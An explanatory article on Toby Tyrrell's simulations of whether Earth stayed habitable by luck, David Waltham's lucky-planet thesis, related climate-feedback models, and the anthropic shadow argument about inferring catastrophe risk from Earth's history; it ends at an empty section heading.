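# Tyrrell's habitability-by-chance simulations and the anthropic shadow argument

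## Why does Earth's long habitability need explaining, and why might luck explain it?

In *Chance played a role in determining whether Earth stayed habitable* (2020), Toby Tyrrell simulated the climates of 100,000 randomly generated planets and concluded that Earth's climate stayed habitable for 3 to 4 billion years partly by luck. He argues that Earth probably has some processes that steady its temperature, but that it could still have become too hot or too cold for life if asteroid impacts or supereruptions had differed in size or timing.

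Tyrrell, an Earth scientist at the University of Southampton, was trying to explain why Earth's surface stayed fit for life for so long when its climate could have failed within a few million years. He calls this the habitability problem. People could exist only if Earth stayed habitable without a break, because life took something like 3 or 4 billion years to get from simple cells to intelligent animals, and one complete failure of the climate in that time would have ended the process.

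The Sun's steady brightening is one reason to expect that Earth would not have stayed habitable. As the Sun fuses hydrogen, its core grows denser and the reactions speed up, so it now heats Earth about 30% more strongly than it did when the planet was young. A slow push of this kind on a planet's temperature is called a long-term forcing. If nothing else had changed, a planet with today's climate would have been frozen solid under the early Sun, and an early Earth with liquid water would have boiling oceans now. Astronomers call this the faint young Sun paradox. Several processes could resolve it, especially in combination, but researchers have not agreed on which ones did.

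The other reason is that Earth's surface holds little carbon compared with the amount that flows through it. Volcanoes add carbon dioxide to the air and rocks remove it, so carbon stays in the air, ocean, soil and living things for only about 100,000 years in total. Tyrrell cites calculations from the 1990s showing that if removal exceeded supply by a sustained 25%, the oceans would freeze within a few million years, while an equal excess of supply would boil them away within a few tens of millions. Earth has stayed habitable for a hundred to a thousand times longer than these periods.

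Neither of Earth's neighbours has a habitable climate today. The surface of Venus averages more than 460 °C and that of Mars less than −50 °C. Mars seems to have had liquid water once, and if so, it had a habitable climate and lost it.

### Silicate weathering as a thermostat

Most Earth scientists think a natural thermostat has kept Earth habitable, and the favoured candidate is silicate weathering. Rain absorbs carbon dioxide from the air and becomes a weak acid, which slowly dissolves silicate rocks such as granite. Rivers carry the dissolved calcium and bicarbonate to the sea, where marine organisms build them into shells and reefs, and the carbon stays in limestone until volcanoes return it to the air. When the planet becomes warmer and wetter, weathering speeds up and removes more carbon dioxide, which weakens the greenhouse effect. When the planet cools, weathering slows and volcanic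 carbon dioxide builds up again.

That makes it a stabilising, or negative, feedback, meaning that it opposes changes in temperature. If warm rocks dissolved more slowly than cold ones, the same cycle would amplify changes and be a destabilising, or positive, feedback. Earth has positive feedbacks too. In an article for The Conversation, Tyrrell gives the example of Arctic sea ice, which reflects sunlight. When it melts, the dark water that replaces it absorbs sunlight, and the extra warmth melts more ice.

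Almost everyone accepts that the weathering feedback exists, but researchers disagree about its strength. Rain can dissolve only the rock it reaches, and field studies suggest that weathering depends heavily on how fast fresh rock comes to the surface, as well as on climate. According to *Future climate forcing potentially without precedent in the last 420 million years*, the supply of fresh minerals limits weathering in many places today, so extra warmth there can do little to speed it up. The climate cooled gradually over the past 65 million years, which should have slowed weathering, but Tyrrell points to geological evidence that the rate did not drop.

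A statistical test gives the thermostat partial support. If nothing restrains a planet's temperature, its swings should keep growing when measured over longer and longer intervals. Arnscheidt and Rothman (2022), in *Presence or absence of stabilizing Earth system feedbacks on different time scales*, looked for this pattern in records of past climate. Between about 4,000 and 400,000 years the swings stop growing, which Arnscheidt and Rothman interpret as evidence of stabilising feedbacks. Over longer intervals they grow again, with no sign of damping. Damping could still be present but hidden, since weathering may itself have changed the climate as mountains rose and plants evolved. But the longer intervals are the ones that matter for habitability over billions of years, and Arnscheidt and Rothman allow that chance may have played a real part in it.

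More recent work suggests that the carbon cycle can also overshoot. UC Riverside (2025) describes the ice ages of Earth's early history as so extreme that a gentle thermostat does not easily explain them. In *Instability in the geological regulation of Earth's climate*, Hülse and Ridgwell (2025) attribute the overshoot to faster feedbacks involving organic matter. Phosphorus feeds plankton, whose remains carry carbon into the sediment. Where the sea is low in oxygen, the sediment releases its phosphorus again, which feeds more plankton and buries more carbon. In their model, this loop can overpower silicate weathering and leave the climate cooler.

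James Lovelock popularised a bolder idea, the Gaia hypothesis, that once life takes hold on a planet, it regulates the climate and keeps conditions comfortable for itself. Lovelock's books first drew Tyrrell to the subject, as he recalls in *The Role of Chance in Earth Staying Habitable*, but he ended up writing a book against the idea. He objects that Gaia has no clear mechanism and does not fit the recent evidence. The mechanism is a problem because natural selection works on organisms, and planets do not reproduce. *The Emergence of Environmental Homeostasis in Complex Ecosystems* records the early form of this objection, that organisms that enjoyed the stable climate without helping to maintain it would prosper at the expense of those that helped. As for the evidence, Tyrrell's list of shocks to the climate includes extreme glaciations that life set off, first when oxygen-producing photosynthesis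 arrived and later when the first forests spread.

Gaia's defenders can appeal to sequential selection, in which a biosphere that destabilises its climate nearly dies out, the survivors recolonise, and after enough resets a stable arrangement emerges and persists. But this assumes that no reset kills all life, and *Persistence selection between simulated biogeochemical cycle variants* notes that this assumption arguably raises the same question Gaia was meant to answer. Most researchers accept that life affects carbon dioxide levels, probably keeping them somewhat lower than they would otherwise be. Kasting (2019) agrees, but still attributes fundamental control to the inorganic carbon cycle.

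### Selection among planets

A sailor who has crossed the ocean forty times in the same ship may have a sound ship or may have been lucky. If thousands of ships set out, a few leaky ones will survive forty crossings by chance, and their sailors will have the same record as those on sound ships. Someone on shore who judged the whole fleet by the ships that returned would be guilty of survivorship bias, the error of treating those that came through a selection as typical of all that entered it. The sailor's position differs from the onlooker's because only a sailor who survived can consider the record at all. Philosophers call this an observation selection effect, in which the evidence is skewed because observers can find themselves only in situations that allow observers.

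The same reasoning applies to planets as to the ships. Tyrrell estimates that our galaxy has around 2 billion Earth-sized planets at a suitable distance from their star. If each had a one-in-a-billion chance of staying habitable for 3 billion years by luck alone, about two would do so, and any creatures that evolved and wondered why their planet had stayed habitable would be living on one of those two. Luck could be enough even at much longer odds if we count the whole visible universe, which David Waltham estimates in *Space Oddity* (2014) has about 10²² stars. Waltham, an Earth scientist at Royal Holloway, University of London, is the leading advocate of the view that Earth has been lucky.

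This reasoning removes an objection to luck as an explanation, but it is not evidence that Earth was lucky. Scientists normally reject explanations that rely on an improbable accident, but that rule is unreliable when observers could not exist without the accident. Astronomers have already applied this reasoning. *Constructing the secular architecture of the solar system II* (2009) does not rule out a model of how the planets reached their orbits just because the model makes Earth's present orbit unlikely. Tyrrell says Earth scientists almost never discuss such selection effects.

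Waltham's favourite example is the origin of life. Life appeared early on Earth, but that may not mean it starts easily. Intelligence took about 4 billion years to follow, and the brightening Sun may leave the planet habitable for only another billion or so. If other planets follow a similar schedule, those where life starts late become uninhabitable before intelligence can evolve. Every intelligent species would then find that life began early on its own planet, whether early starts are common or rare.

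### Waltham's case for a lucky Earth

In his 2014 book *Lucky Planet*, Waltham asks whether four billion years of good weather were an unlikely but necessary condition for intelligent life. He weighs three explanations, which the journalist Matt Ridley lists in *My Times column on the Lucky Planet theory* as God, Gaia and Goldilocks, the last meaning a fluke. Waltham chooses the last. He argues that as the Sun warmed the Earth, unrelated changes on Earth happened to cool it at about the same rate.

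Sunlight reaching Earth has increased by about 90 watts per square metre since the planet was young. Waltham calculates that this should have raised the average temperature by 30 °C with no net feedback from the climate, and by 100 °C or more with the feedbacks that seem to operate today, which on balance amplify warming. The geological evidence is patchy, but it shows no such rise and if anything a slight cooling. Waltham reasons that a thermostat could shrink the warming but should not turn it into cooling, so something else must have had a cooling effect.

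Life caused some of the cooling. The early air probably held a lot of methane, a strong greenhouse gas that microbes produce, until oxygen began to build up about 2.4 billion years ago and helped remove it. Land plants, from about 450 million years ago, sped up weathering and buried carbon. Geological changes contributed more to the cooling. As Earth's interior cooled, volcanoes released less carbon dioxide, and growing continents exposed more rock to weathering. Waltham's later paper *Intrinsic Climate Cooling* draws on carbon-cycle models in which the growth of continents, the falling flow of heat from the interior and biological evolution contribute about equally, so that roughly two-thirds of the cooling is geological.

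Waltham supposes that on most planets the two trends do not match, and the planet becomes too hot or too cold before intelligent life evolves. He says Gaia has "confused cause and effect", because a stable climate came first and made a complex biosphere possible. His 2014 claim that "there is no climate control" was too strong. Arnscheidt and Rothman's damping, on timescales of up to 400,000 years, looks like some control, and *Intrinsic Climate Cooling* itself acknowledges that models of silicate weathering can produce a weak stabilising effect overall. But this control may have been too weak to keep Earth habitable on its own.

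Waltham also looked for a test that did not depend on ancient temperatures. The pull of the Moon and the other planets slowly alters the shape of Earth's orbit and the tilt and direction of its axis, and the climate shifts in step. These are the Milankovitch cycles, which are tied to the recent ice ages. If rapid climate change is bad for a rich biosphere, then observers should tend to find themselves on planets where the cycles run slowly. In 2011 Waltham compared Earth with artificial populations of Earth-like planets, in a paper whose abstract Overcoming Bias reproduced in *Earth Is Not Random*. He made three comparisons:

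- the properties of the Earth-Moon system, and their effect on the tilt of the axis;
- the positions of individual planets, and their effect on how Earth's orbit changes shape;
- the structure of the Solar System as a whole, and its effect on the same thing.

The real Earth had unusually slow cycles in all three cases. Each result was significant at the 5% level or better, and Waltham put the probability of all three arising by chance below one in 100,000. Three independent results at exactly 5% would have a combined probability of only one in 8,000, so at least one must have been much stronger. *Determining Habitability* (2010) reports that in his simulations, up to 98.5% of random planetary systems would give an Earth-like planet significantly faster cycles.

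The planetary comparisons have not held up well. Waltham had found Jupiter within 0.8% of the best possible distance for slow orbital cycles, but he had used approximations that Laplace and Lagrange devised 200 years ago. When Horner and colleagues ran full numerical simulations in 2015, they found no such optimum, and the orbits behaved better the closer Jupiter was to the Sun. *Quantifying the Influence of Jupiter on the Earth's Orbital Cycles* (2019) found that the speed of Earth's cycles was in the middle of the simulated range.

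That leaves the Moon, which is the best place to look for evidence, according to the *Lucky Planet* page on Waltham's website. The Moon is nearly as large as it could be without eventually making Earth's tilt chaotic. In *Is Earth Special?*, a 2019 review, Waltham simulated many moon-forming collisions and found that only about 2% of the moons came closer to the limit without crossing it. This figure depends on an unsettled theory of how young planet-moon pairs lose their spin. There is also no convincing explanation of how a large moon helps keep a planet habitable. The usual explanation is that it steadies the planet's axis, but Waltham found that systems with small moons are more likely to stay stable. He suggests instead that the collision may have helped give Earth a lasting magnetic field by stirring its core.

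Waltham is much more cautious in the review than in the book. He examined eight properties, from the Sun's mass to plate tectonics, and asked whether each one helps life, how rare it is and whether its value looks finely tuned. He found no convincing evidence of selection in any of them. The Sun is heavier than about 86% of stars, for example, but that is only mildly unusual, and every planet will have a few unusual features. He adds, however, that moderately rare features can combine to make a planet very rare. If a dozen independent features each occur on one planet in ten, only one planet in a trillion would have them all, and he estimates that the galaxy has about 200 billion planets.

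Waltham found it suggestive that several different processes that keep Earth habitable may end at similar times. The Sun should allow liquid water on Earth until the planet is about 6.5 billion years old, and the axis should stay stable until about 7.5 billion. The magnetic field and plate tectonics may last until about 10 billion. If each process usually fails too early for observers to evolve, then the few planets that produce observers will mostly be ones where every process lasts just long enough, because planets where one lasts far longer than needed are rarer still. This inference requires the lifetimes to be independent, but the last two are not, since both depend on the cooling of Earth's interior. It also requires the lifetimes to be unusually long, which nobody has shown. Waltham concluded that "we still do not know" whether Earth is typical or a freak.

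The most direct evidence against Tyrrell's case for luck would show that silicate weathering, or some other feedback, was strong enough through most of Earth's history to offset the Sun's brightening on its own. Better estimates of ancient temperatures would help test this, because a feedback that only weakened the warming should have left a slight warming trend. A survey of other planets could also weaken his case if it showed that rocky planets commonly stay temperate for billions of years, because Earth would then have needed no special luck.

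In *Intrinsic Climate Cooling*, Waltham makes a more specific prediction by supposing that all Earth-like planets cool at roughly Earth's pace. Much of the luck then lies in having the right star rather than the right planet. Small stars brighten too slowly to offset the cooling, so a planet of a star with 0.6 times the Sun's mass should freeze over after about 5 billion years even if its climate is very insensitive, and before 1.5 billion years at a more typical sensitivity. If overheating were the only limit, as is conventionally assumed, the same planet would stay habitable for 43 billion years. Old, unfrozen, Earth-like planets around small stars would therefore be evidence against the hypothesis, and Waltham expects space telescopes to be able to look for signs of life on such planets.

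## What did Tyrrell simulate, and what does it show about Earth?

While Waltham looked for signs of luck in Earth's own history and surroundings, Tyrrell simulated a population of invented planets. He ran each planet many times with different chance events to see how much they affected whether it stayed habitable. He made the planets as simple as he could, giving each one only a surface temperature and rules for how that temperature changes, with no oceans, air or rocks.

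### The model

One equation governs every planet:

dT/dt = f(T) + φt

Here T is the surface temperature and t is the time since life began, so dT/dt is the rate at which the planet warms or cools. The term f(T) is the combined effect of all the planet's feedbacks at temperature T. The term φt is the long-term forcing, which starts at zero and grows steadily in one direction.

To make a planet, Tyrrell picks a random number of points, from 2 to 20, and spaces them evenly across the habitable range, which he sets at −10 to 60 °C. At each point he draws a random value of f from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 100 °C per thousand years. The planet warms at temperatures where f is positive and cools where it is negative. He joins the points with straight lines to set f at the temperatures in between.

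A planet has a stable temperature wherever f falls from positive to negative as the temperature rises, because it then warms when it is slightly too cold and cools when it is slightly too hot. The simplest planets have two points, one at each end of the range. One in four of these happens to warm at the cold end and cool at the hot end, so it returns to a stable temperature from anywhere in the range. Planets with more points often have several stable temperatures, but the planet returns to each one only from nearby temperatures. Three planets in four have a zone next to one of the limits where the temperature runs away, and a planet that enters it usually fails within a few thousand years.

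The long-term forcing can eliminate a stable temperature. Suppose a two-point planet warms at 100 °C per thousand years at the cold end and cools at the same rate at the hot end. If φ is 50 °C per thousand years per billion years, then after 2 billion years the forcing cancels the cooling at the hot end, and the planet overheats. This φ is typical, since Tyrrell draws φ from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 50. He estimates that the Sun's brightening alone would correspond to about 70, but he makes long-term warming and cooling equally likely because other slow changes may outweigh a star's brightening.

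Each planet also undergoes perturbations, sudden temperature changes caused by events such as asteroid impacts and supereruptions. On average there are 12,000 small ones of about 2 °C, 220 medium ones of about 8 °C and 2.5 large ones of about 32 °C, and each is equally likely to warm or cool the planet. A run starts at a random temperature within the habitable range. It fails as soon as the temperature leaves that range, and succeeds if the planet stays habitable for 3 billion years, the time Tyrrell allows for intelligence to evolve.

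Each time Tyrrell reran a planet, he kept its feedbacks, long-term forcing and expected number of perturbations the same, and he counts these as mechanism. He redrew the starting temperature and the actual number, timing and size of the perturbations, which he counts as chance. A planet's success rate is the share of its runs in which it stayed habitable for the full 3 billion years.

### The results

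Tyrrell first ran three test planets 1,000 times each, with mild perturbations and no long-term forcing. The planet with no feedbacks failed every time, which is unsurprising because random shocks add up. Even 4,000 small perturbations, the lowest average in the main simulation, would typically move such a planet about 140 °C from its starting temperature, twice the width of the habitable range.

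A planet with unfavourable feedbacks also failed every time. It had five stable temperatures, but at each of the three coldest, a slight cooling could push it down to the next one and eventually out of the habitable range. The third planet had ideal feedbacks, which warmed it strongly whenever it was below the middle of the range and cooled it strongly whenever it was above. It succeeded in all 1,000 runs.

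The main simulation ran each of 100,000 planets 100 times, and 1.45% of the 10 million runs succeeded. If chance alone had decided the outcome, every run would have had the same 1.45% chance of success, and about 77% of planets would have succeeded at least once (1 − (1 − 0.0145)^100). If mechanism alone had decided it, 1,450 planets would have succeeded every time and the rest would have failed every time.

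| | Planets that succeeded at least once | Planets that succeeded every time |
|---|---|---|
| Chance alone | about 77,000 | 0 |
| Tyrrell's simulation | 8,710 | 1 |
| Mechanism alone | 1,450 | 1,450 |

The successes were concentrated in a small minority of planets, so feedbacks clearly mattered. But all but one of those planets also failed at least once, and on average they succeeded in about 17 out of 100 runs.

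Tyrrell also tested whether planets that had stayed habitable would do so again if restarted. In one batch of 1,000 planets, 15 succeeded on the first run and 10 on the second, with 6 succeeding on both. In a larger set, a planet that succeeded on its first run had a 39% chance of succeeding on its second. This would have been 1.45% if success depended only on chance, and 100% if it depended only on mechanism. The figure is higher than the average of 17% because planets with high success rates are the most likely to succeed on a first run. Surviving once is good evidence that a planet is more stable than most, but it does not make a second success likely.

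Earth has had only one run, so Tyrrell thinks the best comparison is with the planets that succeeded on their first run. He concludes that Earth's success "could have gone either way".

### Did the model build in its conclusion?

Waltham thought the results were somewhat inevitable. He told Eos, the news magazine of the American Geophysical Union, in 2021 that Tyrrell had put both luck and stability into his model and then shown that neither could explain the results on its own. He saw the same circularity in Daisyworld, a model that supporters of Gaia often cite, in which black and white daisies regulate the temperature of an imaginary planet. He thought both models show only that an idea can work in principle. Noah Planavsky of Yale told Eos that the study was "paradigm-shifting" because researchers had hardly tried to think about the role of chance.

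Waltham's objection is largely right. A result of pure mechanism would require every planet to be either doomed or safe, whatever perturbations it met. But the random feedbacks give planets a wide range of stability, and the random perturbations vary widely in size, so some planets will almost always be stable enough to survive most sets of perturbations but not all of them.

Tyrrell tested his conclusion with 37 sensitivity analyses, which repeated the simulation on a smaller scale, usually with 1,000 planets run 50 times each. Some changed a number, such as the size of the perturbations, and others changed the model's structure, for example by letting feedbacks alter during a run or by adding other requirements for life. The success rate varied more than 2,000-fold, from about 0.009% when the perturbations were twice as large to 20.5% when the habitable range was −70 to 150 °C. All 37 results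 still fell between those expected from pure chance and from pure mechanism.

This shows that the conclusion does not depend on a particular choice of numbers. It does not answer Waltham, because every version, even the one Tyrrell designed to favour mechanism, kept both random feedbacks and random perturbations. In that version, he removed the large perturbations, halved the number of the others and made the feedbacks 50% stronger. Of the 1,000 planets, 379 then succeeded at least once, but only 26 succeeded all 50 times.

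How much luck was involved is a more useful question, and the answer varied between versions of the model. Among planets that succeeded at least once, the average success rate was 15 to 21% in the standard model, about 4% with doubled perturbations, and about 53% when the upper temperature limit depended on air pressure. The 39% rerun figure also depends on Tyrrell's default settings, so it is not an estimate of Earth's odds of staying habitable.

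The result also depends on what counts as chance. In one version, Tyrrell treated only the feedbacks as mechanism and redrew the long-term forcing and the expected number of perturbations for each run, as if the planet had moved to another star. The average success rate of the sometimes-successful planets fell to about 7%.

The size of the large perturbations is especially hard to justify from Earth's record. Tyrrell lists a cooling of 2 °C after the Toba supereruption, a cooling of up to 10 °C after the asteroid impact that ended the age of dinosaurs, and a warming of 8 °C at the largest mass extinction, but his large perturbations average 32 °C. He argues that Earth's record may be unrepresentative, since observers could exist only on a planet that had escaped anything worse. He also points to the Snowball Earth episodes, when ice covered most or all of the planet, as evidence that life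 may have come close to extinction.

Tyrrell warns that his success rates are not a reliable guide to how common habitable planets are, but he still expects most of the apparent Earth twins that astronomers find to be uninhabitable. The simulation alone cannot support that prediction, because the prediction depends on how stable real planets are.

### Are planets biased towards stability?

Tyrrell assumes that planets in general have no tendency towards either stabilising or destabilising feedbacks, but acknowledges that this could be wrong. Every planet has a stabilising feedback because it loses heat faster as it warms. By the Stefan-Boltzmann law, a body radiates heat in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature. Any planet with oceans also has two destabilising feedbacks. Ice spreads as the planet cools and reflects sunlight, and warmer air holds more water vapour, which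 is a greenhouse gas.

In one sensitivity analysis, Tyrrell added a bias towards stability. This raised the share of successful runs from 1.2% to 3.7%, and the results still fell between the two pure hypotheses. But the bias was weak. By Tyrrell's conversion between heat and temperature change, it was about 0.5 watts per square metre of extra heat loss per degree of warming. *When Stabilizing Feedbacks Wreak Havoc in Habitable Planets* (Langbert, Apai and Malhotra, 2026) uses 2.2 watts per square metre for the extra heat that an Earth-like planet radiates to space per degree of warming. Near freezing, reflection from ice offsets much of this, but at warmer temperatures a realistic bias could be several times stronger than Tyrrell's.

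A model that starts from Earth's known feedbacks still produces many planets that don't stay habitable. In *Not Earth-like Yet Temperate?*, Langbert and Apai (2026) included the three feedbacks that dominate Earth's long-term climate (heat radiated to space, reflection from ice, and silicate weathering) and added a fourth of random strength and direction. They simulated more than 20,000 planets for 5 billion years each. With a brightening star and no fourth feedback, planets spent on average about 40% of the time at temperatures that bacteria can tolerate. This barely changed, to about 38%, with the strongest stabilising feedback, but fell to about 13% with the strongest destabilising one.

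Langbert and Apai place Earth, whose fourth feedback is weak, close to the best point on this curve. We would expect a planet with observers to be there, whether such planets are common or rare. The planets they simulated also received widely varying amounts of starlight and volcanic carbon dioxide, so neither the 40% nor Tyrrell's figures measure Earth's chances.

Extra stabilising feedbacks can make a climate less predictable. In a follow-up with 35,864 simulations, Langbert and colleagues found chaotic behaviour in 10.4% of them, where tiny differences in the starting conditions grew until they changed the planet's whole later history. The share rose to 25.6% when the fourth feedback was stabilising and acted near the freezing point, where it opposed the effect of ice reflecting sunlight. Tyrrell's equation has only one variable and cannot behave chaotically. On a chaotic planet, Tyrrell's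 distinction between chance and mechanism would be harder to make, because the feedbacks would magnify small accidents.

### Evidence from Earth's record and from moving continents

Earth's temperature record is better evidence against the charge of circularity than the sensitivity analyses are, because nobody built luck or stability into it. Arnscheidt and Rothman found stabilising feedback in that record only on timescales of up to about 400,000 years. They suggest that silicate weathering pulls the climate back towards a steady temperature, but that this temperature drifts, for example when mountains rise. Nothing seems to restrain the drift. Tyrrell's long-term forcing has a similar effect, since it moves a planet's stable temperatures and may eventually remove them.

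Their longest records cover only about the past 67 million years, or roughly 2% of the relevant time. Whether the drift is luck is also debatable, because mountain building has physical causes and Tyrrell would count a slow forcing of this kind as mechanism. The drift is lucky only in that no known process kept it within the limits that life needs.

Coy, Kite and Graham (2025) built a physical model of one such source of drift in *The Role of Tectonic Luck in Long-Term Habitability of Abiotic Earth-like Planets*. It simulates lifeless, Earth-like planets whose circular continents move at random speeds in random directions. When continents collide, they raise mountains and expose fresh rock, which speeds up weathering and cools the planet. Elsewhere the soil ages and loses the minerals that weathering needs, so carbon dioxide builds up. A planet fails if its average temperature rises above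 40 °C or falls to freezing.

When collisions were the only source of fresh rock, 16% of planets survived for 4 billion years. Survival rose to 95% when Coy and colleagues assumed that windblown dust and ordinary erosion always supplied a minimum of fresh minerals. For planets with Earth's land area and eight continents, the figures were 10% and 97%. Those planets differed only in where their continents started and how they moved, so survival depended mostly on luck when collisions were the only source, and hardly at all when there was a minimum supply.

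When Coy and colleagues included the brightening of the Sun, survival again depended on chance. These simulations began 3 billion years in the past, with volcanic activity declining over time, and only 32% of the planets survived even with the minimum supply of minerals. A planet needs much more carbon dioxide to stay warm under a fainter Sun, and in their model weathering responds more weakly when carbon dioxide is high. Survival rose to 97% when they also let seawater react with seafloor rock at a rate that increased with temperature.

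These figures suggest that the role of luck depends heavily on seafloor weathering, which geologists can study. If this weathering responds to temperature as strongly as Coy and colleagues assume, continental drift posed little danger to Earth. They stress that the response is poorly known, especially under the conditions of the distant past, and their model assumes that the seafloor never runs out of fresh minerals. The model also leaves out asteroid impacts and gives every planet Earth's chemistry. A survival rate of 97% would therefore not rule out that Earth was lucky to have the right chemistry or to avoid the largest impacts.

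### Can survival make a planet more stable?

Tyrrell's perturbations never benefit a planet, but catastrophes may sometimes leave life better able to survive. Arthur and Nicholson (2024), in *Does Gaia Play Dice?*, explore this with simple games in which the number on a die is the time until it must leave the game or be rolled again. If many dice start together and each leaves when its time is up, the average number among those remaining rises, although no die has changed. Tyrrell's first-run survivors show the same survivorship bias. If a player instead rerolls one ten-sided die whenever its time is up, the average number showing at a random moment is 7 rather than 5.5, because high numbers stay on the table longer.

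In a third game the player gains another die each time the highest number comes up, and counts only the best die in each roll. Now the expected number does increase. Arthur and Nicholson compare the extra dice to the diversity of species that survives a catastrophe and gives life more ways to recover. Arthur, Nicholson and Mayne (2024), in *What doesn't kill Gaia makes her stronger*, found a similar effect in a model of evolving species. A period of severe stress sometimes killed everything, but the biospheres that survived ended up more populous and stable than they would have been without it.

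If this happened on Earth, its prospects improved as life diversified, and most of the luck was needed early. But the improvement is built into the third game, because the player never loses a die, and the game leaves out the risk of a catastrophe that kills everything. Biological feedbacks are also not inherently stabilising, and a planet may not need life to keep its climate steady, as *A whole-planet model of the Earth without life for terrestrial exoplanet studies* (2026) notes. Arthur and Nicholson propose testing for survival with memory in a large survey of other planets. If it is at work, signs of life should on average be stronger on older inhabited planets, while the share of planets that are inhabited should stay roughly constant with age.

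## What is the anthropic shadow argument, and how does Tyrrell's study bear on it?

If observers can arise only on planets that escaped the worst shocks, the history they find on their own planet may be misleadingly mild. In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue that people who use Earth's past to estimate how often asteroid impacts or supereruptions happen will underestimate the frequency of the deadliest ones, because a planet that had recently suffered one would have no observers. They use the term "anthropic shadow" for the range of catastrophes that observers cannot find in their own history.

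Ćirković (2007) had already used the same reasoning in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* to argue against the "rare Earth" view. That view holds that Earth had an unusual run of catastrophes, frequent enough to make room for complex life but too mild to end it.

### The toy model

Take one stretch of the past, such as a million years of human evolution, and one possible catastrophe, such as an eruption on the scale of Toba, the Sumatran volcano that erupted about 74,000 years ago. Let P be the probability that the eruption happens, and Q the probability that our ancestors survive if it does. We can exist in two ways. Either there was no eruption, which has probability 1 − P, or there was one and our ancestors survived it, which has probability PQ. By Bayes's rule, the probability that the eruption happened, given that we exist, is the second way's share of the total:

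P(eruption | we exist) = PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

Ćirković and colleagues set the probability of an eruption, P, at 0.5 and the probability that the population survives one, Q, at 0.1. Out of 1,000 planets like ours, 500 would then have no eruption, and the population would survive on 50 of the other 500. Of the 550 planets with observers, only 50, or 1 in 11, would have an eruption in their past. The true probability, 0.5, is 5.5 times as large, and they call this ratio the overconfidence parameter. In general it equals (1 − P + PQ)/Q, so the bias is largest for rare events. As P approaches zero, the ratio approaches 1/Q, which is 10 in this example.

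The ratio grows without limit as Q approaches zero. If nobody could survive an event, every observer will find no such event in their past, however probable it was. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we cannot estimate the risk of such events from history. Their main example is vacuum decay, a hypothetical process in which a bubble of space drops to a lower energy state and expands at the speed of light, destroying everything it reaches. In 1983 Hut and Rees argued that particle accelerators would not trigger it, partly because Earth and the Moon had survived about 4.5 billion years of cosmic rays that collide at much higher energies. Ćirković and colleagues object that if Earth had been destroyed, nobody would be here to observe it.

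Someone who looks back over a single million-year period will find either an eruption or none, so a frequency of 1/11 would appear only in a record of many such periods. Ćirković and colleagues say that the true probability is 5.5 times "our initial estimate", which suggests that we should multiply the recorded frequency by 5.5 to correct it. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, rejects this correction because surviving many such periods is evidence that eruptions are rare.

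The second model in the 2010 paper does not clearly support a correction either. It divides time into N stretches. In each stretch, a disaster happens with probability α and, if it happens, is lethal with probability β. The chance that observers exist at the end is (1 − αβ)^N. With the numbers from the toy model (α = 0.5, β = 0.9) and four stretches, about 9% of worlds would still have observers. But if those observers count k disasters in their past and start by treating all values of α and β as equally likely, the most probable value of α is k/N, the recorded frequency of disasters.

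### Which hazards lie in the shadow?

The timing of a catastrophe affects how large it must be to prevent our existence. The asteroid that ended the age of dinosaurs probably ruled out intelligent life a few million years later, but humans still existed 65 million years later. A more recent catastrophe leaves less time for recovery, so the anthropic shadow includes smaller events closer to the present.

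Ćirković and colleagues looked for this pattern in a plot of known impact craters by size and age. The corner for large, recent craters is almost empty, with the dinosaur-killing impact as the only clear outlier. They offer this as a possible illustration, but it is weak evidence because large impacts are so rare that a short recent period would probably contain none even without a selection effect. Erosion also removes old craters, especially small ones, so the old craters that remain would tend to be large. The gap would have to be bigger than these two effects can explain to show an anthropic shadow.

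The bias should affect estimates of a hazard's frequency if the hazard could have destroyed our species or its ancestors, if its frequency is uncertain, and if the estimates rest mainly on evidence from Earth. Ćirković and colleagues list impacts, supereruptions, nearby stellar explosions and extreme solar flares. Evidence from elsewhere reduces the bias because our existence did not depend on what happened there. For example, astronomers can count supernovae in other galaxies, including those that would have killed any observers nearby. A survey of the stars around the Sun can also show how likely a close encounter with one is, without reference to Earth's survival.

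The Moon should have the best record of impacts, since it has very little erosion. But precisely dating many lunar craters was not feasible in 2010, and most of the big ones come from an unusually violent period about 4 billion years ago. Ćirković and colleagues acknowledge that telescopic searches for asteroids have become more important than craters for estimating the present danger. Supereruptions are harder to check against evidence from beyond Earth, because their frequency depends on Earth's interior.

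### A limit from Earth's late formation

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, looked for a limit on how often planet-destroying events occur without using Earth's survival as evidence. They were responding to fears that a collider at Brookhaven, in New York, might cause vacuum decay, or create a black hole or a "strangelet", a hypothetical lump of matter that converts ordinary matter into more of itself.

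For black holes and strangelets, they could look at other planets. None of the planets from Mercury to Neptune has collapsed in 4.6 billion years, and humans could still have existed to notice if a distant one had, unless the collapse threw out particles that then destroyed Earth. Stars would capture such particles more easily than planets, so the existence of many stars older than 10 billion years makes that scenario less likely.

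This does not work for vacuum decay, because the bubble travels at the speed of light and nobody can see it coming. Tegmark and Bostrom used Earth's date of formation instead. Suppose that sterilising events hit any region of space at random, once every τ years on average. The probability that a region is still unharmed at time t after the Big Bang is then e^(−t/τ). If f(t) is the rate at which habitable planets form, the formation dates that observers find will follow

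f*(t) ∝ f(t) e^(−t/τ)

The time that observers take to evolve cancels out of the formula because it reduces the chances of early and late planets by the same factor. If τ is short, nearly all observers live on planets that formed early. If τ is 1 billion years, for example, a planet that formed 4 billion years after another is about 55 times less likely to produce observers.

Earth formed 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, late enough to make a short τ implausible. Tegmark and Bostrom took f(t) from simulations of planet formation and ruled out values of τ below 2.5 billion years at 95% confidence, 1.6 billion at 99% and 1.1 billion at 99.9%. If τ were shorter than 1.1 billion years, fewer than one observer in a thousand would live on a planet that formed as late as Earth. Natural collisions that might trigger a disaster are at least 1,000 times as frequent as those in accelerators, so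 Tegmark and Bostrom put the annual risk from accelerators below one in a trillion.

Kent (2005), in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, objected that frequent catastrophes would not necessarily make most civilisations arise earlier than ours. He withdrew the paper two days later, and Tegmark and Bostrom thank him in their revised version for spotting loopholes. Their argument needs a catastrophe that ruins a whole region and stops new planets from forming there. If each planet faced its own risk from the day it formed, late planets would be as likely as early ones to produce observers, and we could not infer the risk from Earth's formation date.

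The limit covers only events that permanently sterilise a planet, so it excludes the kind of catastrophe in the toy model, which might kill every human but spare other life.

### A limit from humanity's history

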